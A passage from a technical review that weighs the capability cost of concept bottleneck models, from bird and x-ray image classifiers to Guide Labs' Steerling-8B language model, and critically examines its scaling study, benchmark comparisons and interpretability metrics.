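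Even the bird result reverses when the backgrounds change between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Attributes such as wing colour occur in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a less useful shortcut for predicting them. Human corrections can also outweigh a small loss in accuracy. On x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

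### What concept embeddings gave up

Concept embedding models, which give each concept a vector as well as a score, narrow the gap. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested one on the CUB bird dataset, where it identified 76.9% of species correctly, compared with 72.6% for a joint bottleneck.

They then trained a new linear classifier on only the concept scores from each model. It reached 69.7% accuracy with the embedding model's scores and 69.0% with the bottleneck's, so most of the embedding model's advantage came from information in its vectors that was missing from its readable scores. When they trained both models on the original labels for each photograph, the embedding model itself reached 67.5% accuracy, but a classifier trained on its scores reached only 52.2%, compared with 57.2% for one trained on the bottleneck's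 scores.

The embedding model's concept scores can badly mislead a user who inspects them. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to, such as the wing for a wing-colour concept. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, but the model's predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

The same audit casts doubt on CUB accuracy as a measure of capability cost. The majority-vote labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because a bird's legs or belly may be out of view. A classifier given the true labels for each photograph identified just 37.5% of species. This makes accuracies above 70% hard to attribute to the annotated concepts alone, although 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and a network may detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label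 records.

Much of the remaining accuracy seems to come from the rest of the photograph. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the backbone to small patches of the image, the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. Changing the backbone may have had other effects, so the 29-point drop is a rough guide, but it suggests that a bottleneck whose scores reflected only local evidence for each concept would lose far more than the 2.4 points in Koh and colleagues' comparison.

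### Bottlenecks without human labels

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so later designs convert networks that are already trained. A post-hoc bottleneck uses labelled examples or text descriptions to find a direction for each concept in the network's hidden state. A label-free bottleneck uses a language model to list useful concepts and CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to provide training targets.

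In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) also dropped the predefined concept list. Their method splits the backbone's activations into recurring directions and trains a sparse linear head on how strongly each one is present. A gate removes weak directions from each prediction. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the model used an average of 21 of its 3,000 directions per image, while a label-free bottleneck used 4,238 of 4,521. Removing the gate and a related dropout step raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.6%, so using fewer concepts reduced accuracy only slightly.

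Discovered directions have no names. Schrodi and colleagues showed that deleting the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw sharply weakened one direction, but a person still has to recognise what a direction represents before it counts as a concept. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) automates this step by having a multimodal language model summarise the images that most activate each direction. It then uses a language model to score the results and discards directions that look unhelpful or describe the background.

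Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the small gaps for label-free bottlenecks, two to three points, can be meaningless. If a linear layer W_c turns the hidden state h into concept scores, and a linear head W_f turns those into class scores, the output W_f · W_c · h is a single linear function of h. With enough concepts, the head can reproduce any linear classifier on the backbone, whatever the concepts are named. Tapli and colleagues built such a bottleneck with random strings of letters as its concepts, and it still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

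Tapli and colleagues made the concept layer non-linear, and accuracy then fell by about 25 points when they used random words as concepts. With relevant concepts, the non-linear bottleneck reached 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same backbone. Training the head to imitate that classifier raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 85.5%, though they acknowledge that they have not established whether the imitation adds leakage.

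The table compares each bottleneck with the unconstrained model from the same study. The results with human labels come from Koh and colleagues, those for label-free and discovered concepts from Schrodi and colleagues, and those for non-linear bottlenecks from Tapli and colleagues.

| Dataset | Bottleneck | Its accuracy | Unconstrained model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | Human labels, sequential | 75.7% | 82.5% | 6.8 |
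| CUB | Human labels, joint | 80.1% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| CUB | Label-free | 74.4% | 76.7% | 2.3 |
| CUB | Discovered | 74.6% | 76.7% | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | Label-free | 78.1% | 80.9% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | Discovered | 79.0% | 80.9% | 1.9 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | Label-free | 50.7% | 53.7% | 3.0 |
| Places-365 | Discovered | 50.9% | 53.7% | 2.8 |
| Places-365 | Non-linear, imitating | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |
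| ImageNet, 100 classes | Non-linear, imitating | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | The same with the strongest backbone and best concept scorer | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |

Schrodi and colleagues also list a post-hoc bottleneck at 58.8% on birds, but the table leaves it out because the figure appears to come from earlier work with a weaker backbone. The choice of backbone can easily affect accuracy much more than the bottleneck does. The label-free method scores 72.0% on ImageNet in its original paper and 78.1% in Schrodi and colleagues' comparison, a difference about twice the gap between the method and the unconstrained model.

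The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 1.2 points with the weakest backbone and 0.4 points with the strongest (last row), when each uses the vision-language model that scores concepts best for it. The gap shrinks mostly because the unconstrained model makes fewer errors with a stronger backbone. Compared with the unconstrained model, the bottleneck model makes about 14% more errors with the weakest backbone, 12% more with the strongest, and 7% more with the two in between. Four backbones are too few to establish a trend.

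On six image datasets, *AnyBottle* (2026) matches or exceeds the accuracy of the unconstrained networks it learns from, with far fewer concepts than earlier methods that don't use human labels. On three of the datasets, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that a few concepts are nearly enough on CUB, where a sequentially trained model reached 72.1% with 16 attributes and 73.8% with all 112. This may be due more to the labels than to the birds themselves, because even a short list of attributes can serve as a code for the species.

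### The quality of machine-made labels

A concept bottleneck that predicts the right class from wrongly labelled concepts keeps its accuracy but is not interpretable. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by giving several designs the same human-written concept lists and comparing machine-made labels with human ones.

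Label quality varied widely between datasets. On birds, the object detector Grounding DINO was right about 97% of the attributes it marked as present (precision) and found 90% of those that were there (recall). On computer-generated shapes, its precision was 18% and its recall 64%. On celebrity faces, none of the three labelling models exceeded 70% on either measure. Debole and colleagues suspect that the generated shapes were too unlike the models' training images, since concepts such as "red" should not have been difficult.

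Poor concept labels often did not reduce accuracy on the main task. On birds, a label-free bottleneck had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.68 for species, almost equal to the 0.69 of a bottleneck trained on human labels. For predicting the concepts, the label-free model scored 0.25 and the human-labelled model 0.91. On faces, the label-free model predicted the celebrity's gender better than the human-labelled one (0.99 to 0.95), although its concept predictions were much worse. The concept scores are areas under a curve on which random guessing would normally give 0.5. A score of 0.25 is therefore odd, and the ranking of the models is safer evidence than the exact figures.

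The model trained on Grounding DINO's labels had much better bird concepts, with a score of 0.79, but its F1 for species was only 0.60. The machine-labelled model with the most faithful concepts therefore did noticeably worse on the main task.

The length of the concept list also affects accuracy. LaBo reached 81% accuracy on birds in its original paper but had an F1 of 0.27 when Debole and colleagues limited it to the 112 human attributes. They attribute the low score mainly to LaBo's lack of a backbone pretrained on birds. More generally, they note that the original evaluations used up to ten thousand machine-written concepts, and they suggest that a long list preserves information about the classes even if the concepts are meaningless.

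### Is a trade-off necessary?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. There is rarely one best model for a finite dataset, and random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform about equally well on the same data despite working very differently. Rudin calls these nearly equally accurate models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models simple enough for people to understand.

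Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black-box models with explanations, but an interpretable model performed just as well.

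Interpretability can also improve accuracy over the course of a project. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

However, the strongest of these cases involve tables of meaningful features. Variables such as "age" and "prior arrests" are already concepts, so the model only has to combine them in a way people can read. An image classifier must also infer concepts from pixels, and many of the bird bottleneck's errors probably arise in that step. Rudin makes much the same distinction, saying that differences between algorithms tend to be small for structured data with meaningful features. For images, Rudin relies on networks that compare parts of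 a picture with parts of training pictures and are approximately as accurate as the networks they came from. These networks show which parts look alike without naming a concept.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, sets out principles for interpretable models and tries to dispel common misunderstandings about them. Koh and colleagues' results on raw images give mixed support to the view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. The bottleneck model for x-rays lost no accuracy, but the one for birds did, especially compared with the side-branch control.

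*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for raw data. Their method lets a language model propose a concept, label every example with it, and keep or reject it according to how well it predicts held-out data. This resembles Rudin's recommended cycle of reading and revising. Across 37 small tasks of telling apart birds in the same family, the method averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for a ResNet image classifier. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and Feng and colleagues trained only the ResNet's last layer, which overfitted. The concept labels also came from GPT-4o-mini, a much larger and opaque network. The final step is readable, but the comparison does not show that a readable model can match an opaque one of the same size.

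The many-good-models argument also depends on how finely the data can distinguish models. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which leaves many models effectively tied. With a billion tokens of text, researchers can reliably measure a difference of 0.01 nats in a language model's loss, and far fewer models count as equally good. Even if many remain, they might all be networks that are equally hard to read. Rudin accepts that interpretable models may be difficult to find by optimisation.

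Rudin's claim is about designers who can choose what kind of interpretability they want. A designer who fixes a list of concepts in advance gives up most of that freedom. If the list is incomplete, the missing information limits performance, and searching for a better model cannot remove that limit.

### From classifiers to general-purpose models

The mechanisms in these experiments should carry over to larger models better than the numbers. Koh and colleagues' control shows that a concept loss need not harm the main task, and the random-string experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate even when its concepts are meaningless. Neither result depends on the task being image classification.

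The size of the gap depends on how much the concepts have to cover, and a classifier's concepts only have to cover one task. Ten concepts nearly determine an arthritis grade, but no similarly short list determines the next word of an arbitrary text. A strict bottleneck for classifying bird species can discard the number of birds in the picture and the kind of tree they are sitting in without losing accuracy. A general-purpose model that discarded this information would fail when asked about it, so a strict bottleneck for text generation would need a far longer list of concepts.

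Classifier studies also provide little evidence about whether training a backbone with concepts from the start reduces its capability. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, and most later designs leave the backbone unchanged and add a concept layer. In both cases, pretraining, the most compute-intensive part of training, took place without concept supervision. If concept supervision slows the learning of general features during pretraining, these comparisons cannot detect it.

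These results also do not provide a scaling law. Tapli and colleagues' four backbones differ in training data and methods as well as size, so the narrowing gap between 91% and 97% accuracy cannot be attributed to scale.

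## Concept modules in language models: the measured cost

Two groups have tried concept layers in large language models. One fine-tuned existing models, and the other, Guide Labs, trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch so that concepts could shape its backbone from the start.

### Text classification

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) began with classification. For each class in a dataset, they asked ChatGPT for relevant concepts, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews, and ended up with 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They used a sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to score how well each training text matched each concept. They trained a bottleneck on top of a pretrained language model to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear head to predict the class from the bottleneck's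 outputs.

The table compares this model with RoBERTa, the same pretrained model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Bottleneck, raw scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

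With corrected scores, the bottleneck comes within 0.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset and is slightly ahead on two. But the correction uses the class labels, setting a concept's score to zero on every training text whose class differs from the one ChatGPT listed the concept for. A positive review that complains about the prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced", and the pattern of zeros reveals the class. A bottleneck that learns these targets learns the class along with the concepts, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are sufficient.

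The raw scores are a better guide to the lost capability, and they drop by 0.9 to 5.0 percentage points. On Yelp, the error rate roughly triples, from 2.2% to 6.9%. Some of that may be due to bad labels rather than the bottleneck, because the embedding model sometimes gives a text the wrong score.

The corrected concepts keep some of their meaning. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced", the classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and a separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews described something as overpriced.

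### Text generation

For generation, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and used each dataset's class labels as the concepts, so the news model had only four: world, sport, business and technology. Because knowing that an article is about sport does not determine whether the next word is "the" or "goal", they added a layer of unlabelled neurons alongside the concept layer and fed both into a linear head.

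As with any bypass, the head can then make predictions without using the concepts. If the unlabelled neurons also encode the topic, turning up the "sport" neuron may not make the model write about sport.

Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to remove concept information from the unlabelled layer. They trained a small linear classifier to predict the concept from this layer, while training the layer to make the classifier's predictions as close to uniform as possible. If this works, a linear classifier can no longer find any concept information in the layer, though the layer might still hold some in a more complicated form. The classifier is only needed during training.

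The researchers tested whether they could control the model's output by setting one concept neuron to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the model wrote text of the intended class. They also measured the text's perplexity.

| Dataset | On-target text, without → with adversarial training | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | Perplexity, concepts without adversarial training | Perplexity, concepts with it |
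|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 57% → 82% | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 69% → 95% | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 52% → 85% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 21% → 76% | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

Adversarial training made the concepts far more effective. The full model had worse perplexity than the ordinary one on three of the four datasets, and on Yelp its perplexity was nearly twice as high, a difference of about 0.68 nats per token. Removing concept information does not explain most of the increase on Yelp, because perplexity there was already 12.4 without adversarial training. On film reviews, however, adversarial training nearly doubled the perplexity.

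Sun and colleagues used an unmodified Llama 3 8B to measure how predictable each model's generated text was. They did not measure how well each model predicted held-out text, so these differences are not loss offsets. A model that wrote bland, repetitive sentences could score well. Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because disfluent text can quickly reach a perplexity of about 500. The measure is good for detecting gibberish, but it's too crude to show a small loss in capability.

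### How Guide Labs' module works

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, which an automatic annotator had labelled with concepts from a fixed library of 33,732. The model also learns three times as many "unknown" concepts (101,196) without labels.

Two small networks read the hidden state h and give each known concept an activation k_i and each unknown concept an activation u_j, all between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a vector, K_i or U_j, of the same length as h. The module then computes

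k̂ = Σ k_i · K_i

û = Σ u_j · U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

and passes k̂ + û + ε to the output head. Because the head is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of a contribution from every concept and one from the residual term ε. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to each prediction, and the residual absorbs whatever they leave out.

The annotator labels chunks of text, not individual tokens. To compare its predictions with these labels, the model computes the probability that a concept appears at least once in a chunk, which is 1 − Π(1 − k_t), where k_t is the concept's activation at token t. If "legal language" has an activation of 0.5 at three tokens and zero elsewhere, the probability for the chunk is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

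Training adds three losses to the language-modelling loss. The first penalises wrong concept predictions, the second trains the unknown concepts to reproduce the part of h that the known concepts leave out, and the third discourages known and unknown concepts from carrying the same information. During pretraining, the second and third losses update only the network that predicts the unknown concepts, so only the concept loss can interfere with how language modelling trains the backbone.

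That competition may be mild, because the concept loss makes up a tiny part of the total loss. Koh and colleagues summed the errors on all their concepts, but Madsen and colleagues take the average. By the end of training, that average was about 0.002, whereas the sum over all 33,732 concepts would have been about 67. All the losses have the same weight, and adding concepts to the library would not automatically increase the concept loss's share. However, a small loss can still have a large gradient, so this is only a plausible reason to expect little interference.

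### What the residual does

The head always receives the original hidden state, so deleting the module from the finished model would not change any of its predictions. For measuring capability, the module is therefore closer to a side branch than to a strict bottleneck.

Raising a concept's activation has an effect only if the residual keeps its old value. If the model recomputes the residual afterward, the residual cancels the change.

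Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to the residual during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%. To test the effect of removing the residual entirely, they trained two models with about 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual and one whose head received only k̂ + û. The second model's loss was higher almost from the start and never caught up. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing which of four endings best continues a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with the residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance.

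Even the model without a residual had more than 100,000 unlabelled concepts, so it was not a strict bottleneck. A model restricted to the known concepts would presumably have done worse.

But the experiment may exaggerate the cost of forcing predictions through concepts. To save memory, the module builds the vectors for unknown concepts from only 256 shared directions, while the model's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions. However many unknown concepts there are, their sum û can vary only within those 256 directions. With the residual in place, this limit did not affect capability, but it raised the residual's share of the predictions from about 10% to about 20%. Without the residual, the head loses much of what lies outside those directions. Removing the residual from a model with unrestricted concept vectors would show how much of the damage comes from this limit.

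An earlier design may have come close to that. In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues described the cost of their module as a "fixed tax". Their equations had no separate residual, and they gave each concept its own vector without mentioning shared directions. They compared three model sizes with and without the module, for both kinds of backbone, and found only small gaps in average accuracy on five benchmarks. If the models matched that description, the later damage may be due mainly to the compressed vectors, but if the models did have a residual, the "fixed tax" was not the cost of a bottleneck.

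Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This seems to conflict with the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, but the two findings are compatible because a model trained with an unreliable residual can learn to work without it, while still benefiting during training from a direct path between the output and the full hidden state. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage that prediction loss would reveal. If the 8B model's loss also barely changed, that would be good evidence that a large model can send nearly everything through its concepts, most of them unnamed, with little loss of capability.

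### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues measured how the concept module affects scaling in autoregressive language models, which predict the next token, and in diffusion language models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in masked tokens. For each kind, with and without the module, they trained four to six model sizes at each of four compute budgets. They fitted the lowest losses to a power law, L(C) = a · C^α, and estimated the irreducible loss from a separate fit to all the runs.

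| Model | Compute budgets (FLOPs) | Loss exponent α | Irreducible loss in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10^19 to 3.1 × 10^20 | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

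They conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each backbone and that its cost does not grow with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that four measures of the concepts themselves improve with compute.

A fixed shift in the exponent changes the ratio between two models' losses as compute increases, so it isn't equivalent to a fixed offset in loss. Between 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs, which all four families cover, the fits imply that the concept models' loss falls relative to their twins' by about 2.3% for autoregressive models and 4.3% for diffusion models, or roughly 0.07 and 0.13 nats at a loss of 3 nats. That change is about as large as a small offset, and the initial gap can't be calculated from the exponents. Madsen and colleagues' table of results gives exponents and irreducible losses but not the gap in nats at equal compute,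 although both versions of each backbone have runs at 10^19 and 3 × 10^19 FLOPs.

Taken literally, the fits imply that concept modules make language models scale better and that models with them will eventually overtake those without. Madsen and colleagues offer a more likely explanation, which is that the overhead of a fixed library handicaps the smallest models. By their formula, the number of operations needed to train on one token is

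6P + 12LdN + 12dn + 6R(2d + m)

The first two terms are for the backbone, which has P parameters, L layers and a hidden state of length d, and takes N input tokens. The other terms are for the module, which has n known concepts, m unknown concepts and R = 256 shared directions. The last column shows the shares the formula gives for their models.

| Backbone parameters | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of training operations |
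|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 66% |
| 87 million | 55% | 34% |
| 401 million | 26% | 16% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 9% |
| 5.7 billion | 5% | 4% |
| 8 billion (Steerling-8B) | 4% | 3% |

If overhead were the only cost, matching an unconstrained model at 8 billion parameters would take about 3% more compute.

Overhead probably doesn't explain all of the change in the exponents, though. Suppose the best model at the lowest budget has a backbone of at least 87 million parameters, so that the module uses at most about a third of the compute. With an exponent of −0.06, losing a third of the compute raises the loss by about 2.5%. But over the full range of budgets for the concept models, the steeper exponents lower the loss by an additional 3.4% or so for autoregressive models and 6.3% for diffusion models. Some of the difference may come from interference that fades as the backbone grows, as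 the capacity account predicts. It could also be error from fitting a curve to only four points.

The estimates of irreducible loss are even less certain. A permanent loss of information would raise the irreducible loss, but the fitted value is lower with the module for both backbones. The handicap to small models could also produce this result by making the fitted curve too steep. The intervals for each pair also overlap. For diffusion models, the reported loss is an estimate of an upper bound, and the choice of estimation method can shift it by up to a nat. Madsen and colleagues use the same method within each pair, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute values mean little.

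The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list differ by a factor of about 50 overall and by no more than 31 for any one kind of model. They describe the study as spanning three orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of about 1,000.

The study provides some evidence that the module's harm to capability does not grow rapidly with compute. If the harm grew with compute, the concept models' curves should have been flatter than their twins', but both were steeper. The handicap to the smallest models could be hiding a slow increase, but it would have to be larger to hide a fast one. Refitting the curves without the lowest compute budget would be a simple check. This evidence applies only to models that keep the residual.

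The results also change the meaning of the original "fixed tax". Ismail and colleagues plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes and found that the curves with and without the module were nearly parallel. Parallel lines on such a plot mean that the module raises the whole loss, including the irreducible part, by a constant percentage. With an irreducible loss of 1.86 nats, a 2% increase would add about 0.04 nats that no amount of compute could remove. The newer curves converge instead, so if the trend is real, the module adds less loss as compute grows.

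### Predicting the 8B model's loss

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict the loss of Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them. The fit with an irreducible term predicted 2.61 nats, and a plain power law predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72.

An error of 0.11 nats is respectable for such a long extrapolation but too large for measuring the module's cost. With their estimate of the irreducible loss, the shortfall corresponds to roughly a factor of three in compute. The prediction shows that small concept models can help forecast a large one, but forecasting the capability cost would also require a prediction for an 8B model without concepts.

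### Steerling-8B and its peers

At full scale, the evidence is a comparison of Steerling-8B with models from other companies and institutes, which Madsen and colleagues report used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows results on HellaSwag, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and the average over seven benchmarks. The last column gives that average without GSM8K.

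| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
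| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average score is about 11% below the mean of its peers, a gap that Madsen and colleagues round to 10%. It scores higher than Llama 2 and DeepSeek but almost 16 points lower than OLMo 2. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the interpretable design does not reduce capability.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the models differ in too many other ways. Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek depends entirely on its GSM8K score, which reflects the training data more than the architecture. After the main training run on 1.2 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B scored 14.0, similar to the other two models. Training on a further 150 billion tokens, with much more mathematics and code, raised the score to 44.4.

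The masking schedule, which has nothing to do with concepts, has probably also made Steerling-8B look worse. During the main run, the average share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80%. MMLU scores peaked about halfway through and then fell by around a quarter, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the heavy masking. To check, they continued training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens with two different masking schedules. MMLU was 28.0 with heavy masking and 41.6 with a uniform mix of light and heavy masking. In their earlier tests at about 1.5 billion parameters, the schedule used in the main run had looked slightly better than the alternative. Small experiments could miss an effect of the concept module in the same way.

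LLaDA is the most useful model to compare with Steerling-8B because it is also a diffusion model but has no concept module. The two are almost level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, by 75.9 to 73.6. But LLaDA leads by about 20 points on MMLU and 26 on GSM8K. Steerling-8B may have seen too little text about academic subjects and mathematics, or concept training may have made facts harder to learn. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, since LLaDA also had different data and more compute.

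The gap is wider after the models are fine-tuned to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6, while five peers ranged from 27.9 to 55.4. Its score was about 26% below their mean, and DeepSeek, which it had beaten before fine-tuning, was now ahead. The developers of these models used different data and methods for this stage too, so the change may have nothing to do with the module. Even so, the 10% figure for the base model should not be applied to the instruction-tuned version.

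One experiment at 8B isolates the effect of extra interpretability training. Madsen and colleagues added four short phases to a 10-billion-token training run to teach the model to respond when someone adds a concept's vector to its hidden states. The resulting model averaged 51.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 52.0 for the same run without those phases. The extra training barely changed the average, but both models already had the concept module, so the experiment doesn't measure how the module itself affects capability.

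### The missing control

Comparing Steerling-8B with a model that has the same data, backbone and masking schedule but no concept module would settle how the module affects capability. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. Training one would take a lot of compute, since the main training run alone took 320 GPUs about three weeks. The closest substitutes are the pairs in the scaling study, whose largest matched budget is several hundred times smaller than Steerling-8B's.

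No outside group seems to have repeated the scaling study either. Independent results would be especially valuable because Guide Labs sells Steerling-8B through a product called Clarity and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The company has released the model's weights, so other researchers can delete the residual and measure the change in loss. Finding out how concept training affected the backbone would require a second model trained without it.

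## How concept training changes the features a model learns

Two networks can predict text equally well and still represent it very differently. Even when concept training barely reduces a model's capability, it may have reorganised the backbone's hidden state around named concepts, or it may have fitted a readout to features that would have formed anyway. Steerling-8B provides the most detailed evidence, because Madsen and colleagues describe which loss trains which part of the model and tracked the quality of its concepts throughout training.

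### Which losses reach the backbone

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û, the sum over unknown concepts, and the hidden state h minus the true known concepts. Training could reduce this loss by improving û or by changing h. Changing h could harm the model's predictions, because the backbone could lower the loss by erasing a detail that helps to predict rare words but that û cannot express. Madsen and colleagues prevent this by detaching the gradient, which treats h as a fixed target, so the loss trains only the unknown-concept network. They also detach the gradient for the independence loss, which penalises overlap between known and unknown concepts.

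The gradient of the concept loss, by contrast, passes through the network that detects known concepts and into the backbone, so this loss is the main way concept training could interfere with language modelling.

The strength of its push varies from token to token. Let k_t be a concept's activation at token t, and let p = 1 − Π(1 − k_t) be the resulting probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk. Differentiating the loss with respect to the raw score behind k_t gives

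upward push if the chunk has the label: k_t · (1 − p) / p

downward push if it does not: k_t

with both divided by the number of concepts. Suppose "legal language" has activations of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 at three tokens. Then p is about 0.6, and a positive label pushes the three scores up by 0.34, 0.07 and 0.07. The loss works mainly where the concept is already active, and it stops pushing once one token is confident. That asks less of the backbone than representing "legal language" at every word of a contract, which is another reason to expect only mild interference.

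The concept loss trains the detector, but not the vector K_i that determines how a known concept affects the output. K_i can learn only from the language-modelling loss, and often it can't learn from that either. When the model uses its own concept predictions and keeps the whole residual, the parts add up to h whatever K_i is, so K_i gets no gradient unless the code blocks gradients through the residual. Dropping part of the residual breaks this cancellation, and substituting true labels for the model's predictions can too.

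The backbone became less isolated in mid-training, the 150-billion-token stage after the main run. Madsen and colleagues added a second independence term, which penalises overlap between the known concepts and the residual. Because the residual contains h, this term can also change the backbone. Their explanation seems to imply that the original term sometimes did so during pretraining too, on steps where teacher forcing replaced û with a value computed directly from h.

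### What the four interpretability metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues track concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution and known concept alignment. The first three are close to quantities that training optimises, so their improvement mainly shows that training worked.

Concept loss is the detector's average error on held-out text. A low loss is easy to achieve when nearly every concept is absent from nearly every chunk, so the 8B model's loss of 0.002 is, on its own, little evidence that it detects concepts well. In tests, the automatic annotator assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A predictor that ignored the text and predicted that average frequency for every concept would have a loss of about 0.0023, though this comparison is rough because the number of labels varies between datasets. Precision and recall would be more informative.

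Independence loss measures the linear association between the known and unknown parts:

‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d² · (M − 1))

Φ and Ψ hold the known and unknown vectors at M masked tokens, after subtracting their averages, and d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state. The measure depends on the size of the vectors as well as their overlap, so doubling both sets of vectors multiplies it by 16 without changing the correlation between them.

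Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, known or unknown, rather than from the residual. It sums absolute values, so contributions that cancel still count. If the known concepts contribute 5, the unknown ones −5 and the residual 1, concept contribution is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the final score equals the residual's contribution.

Alignment is the one metric that pretraining does not directly optimise. It is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens most favoured by a known concept's vector match the concept's name and description. Any match has to come from the language-modelling loss acting on K_i.

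The table compares Steerling-8B's measured values with two forecasts fitted to smaller diffusion models. One forecast uses total compute, and the other treats parameters and training tokens separately.

| Metric | Better direction | Improves mainly with | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | Parameters | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
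| Independence loss | Lower | Parameters | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | Both | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | Tokens | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

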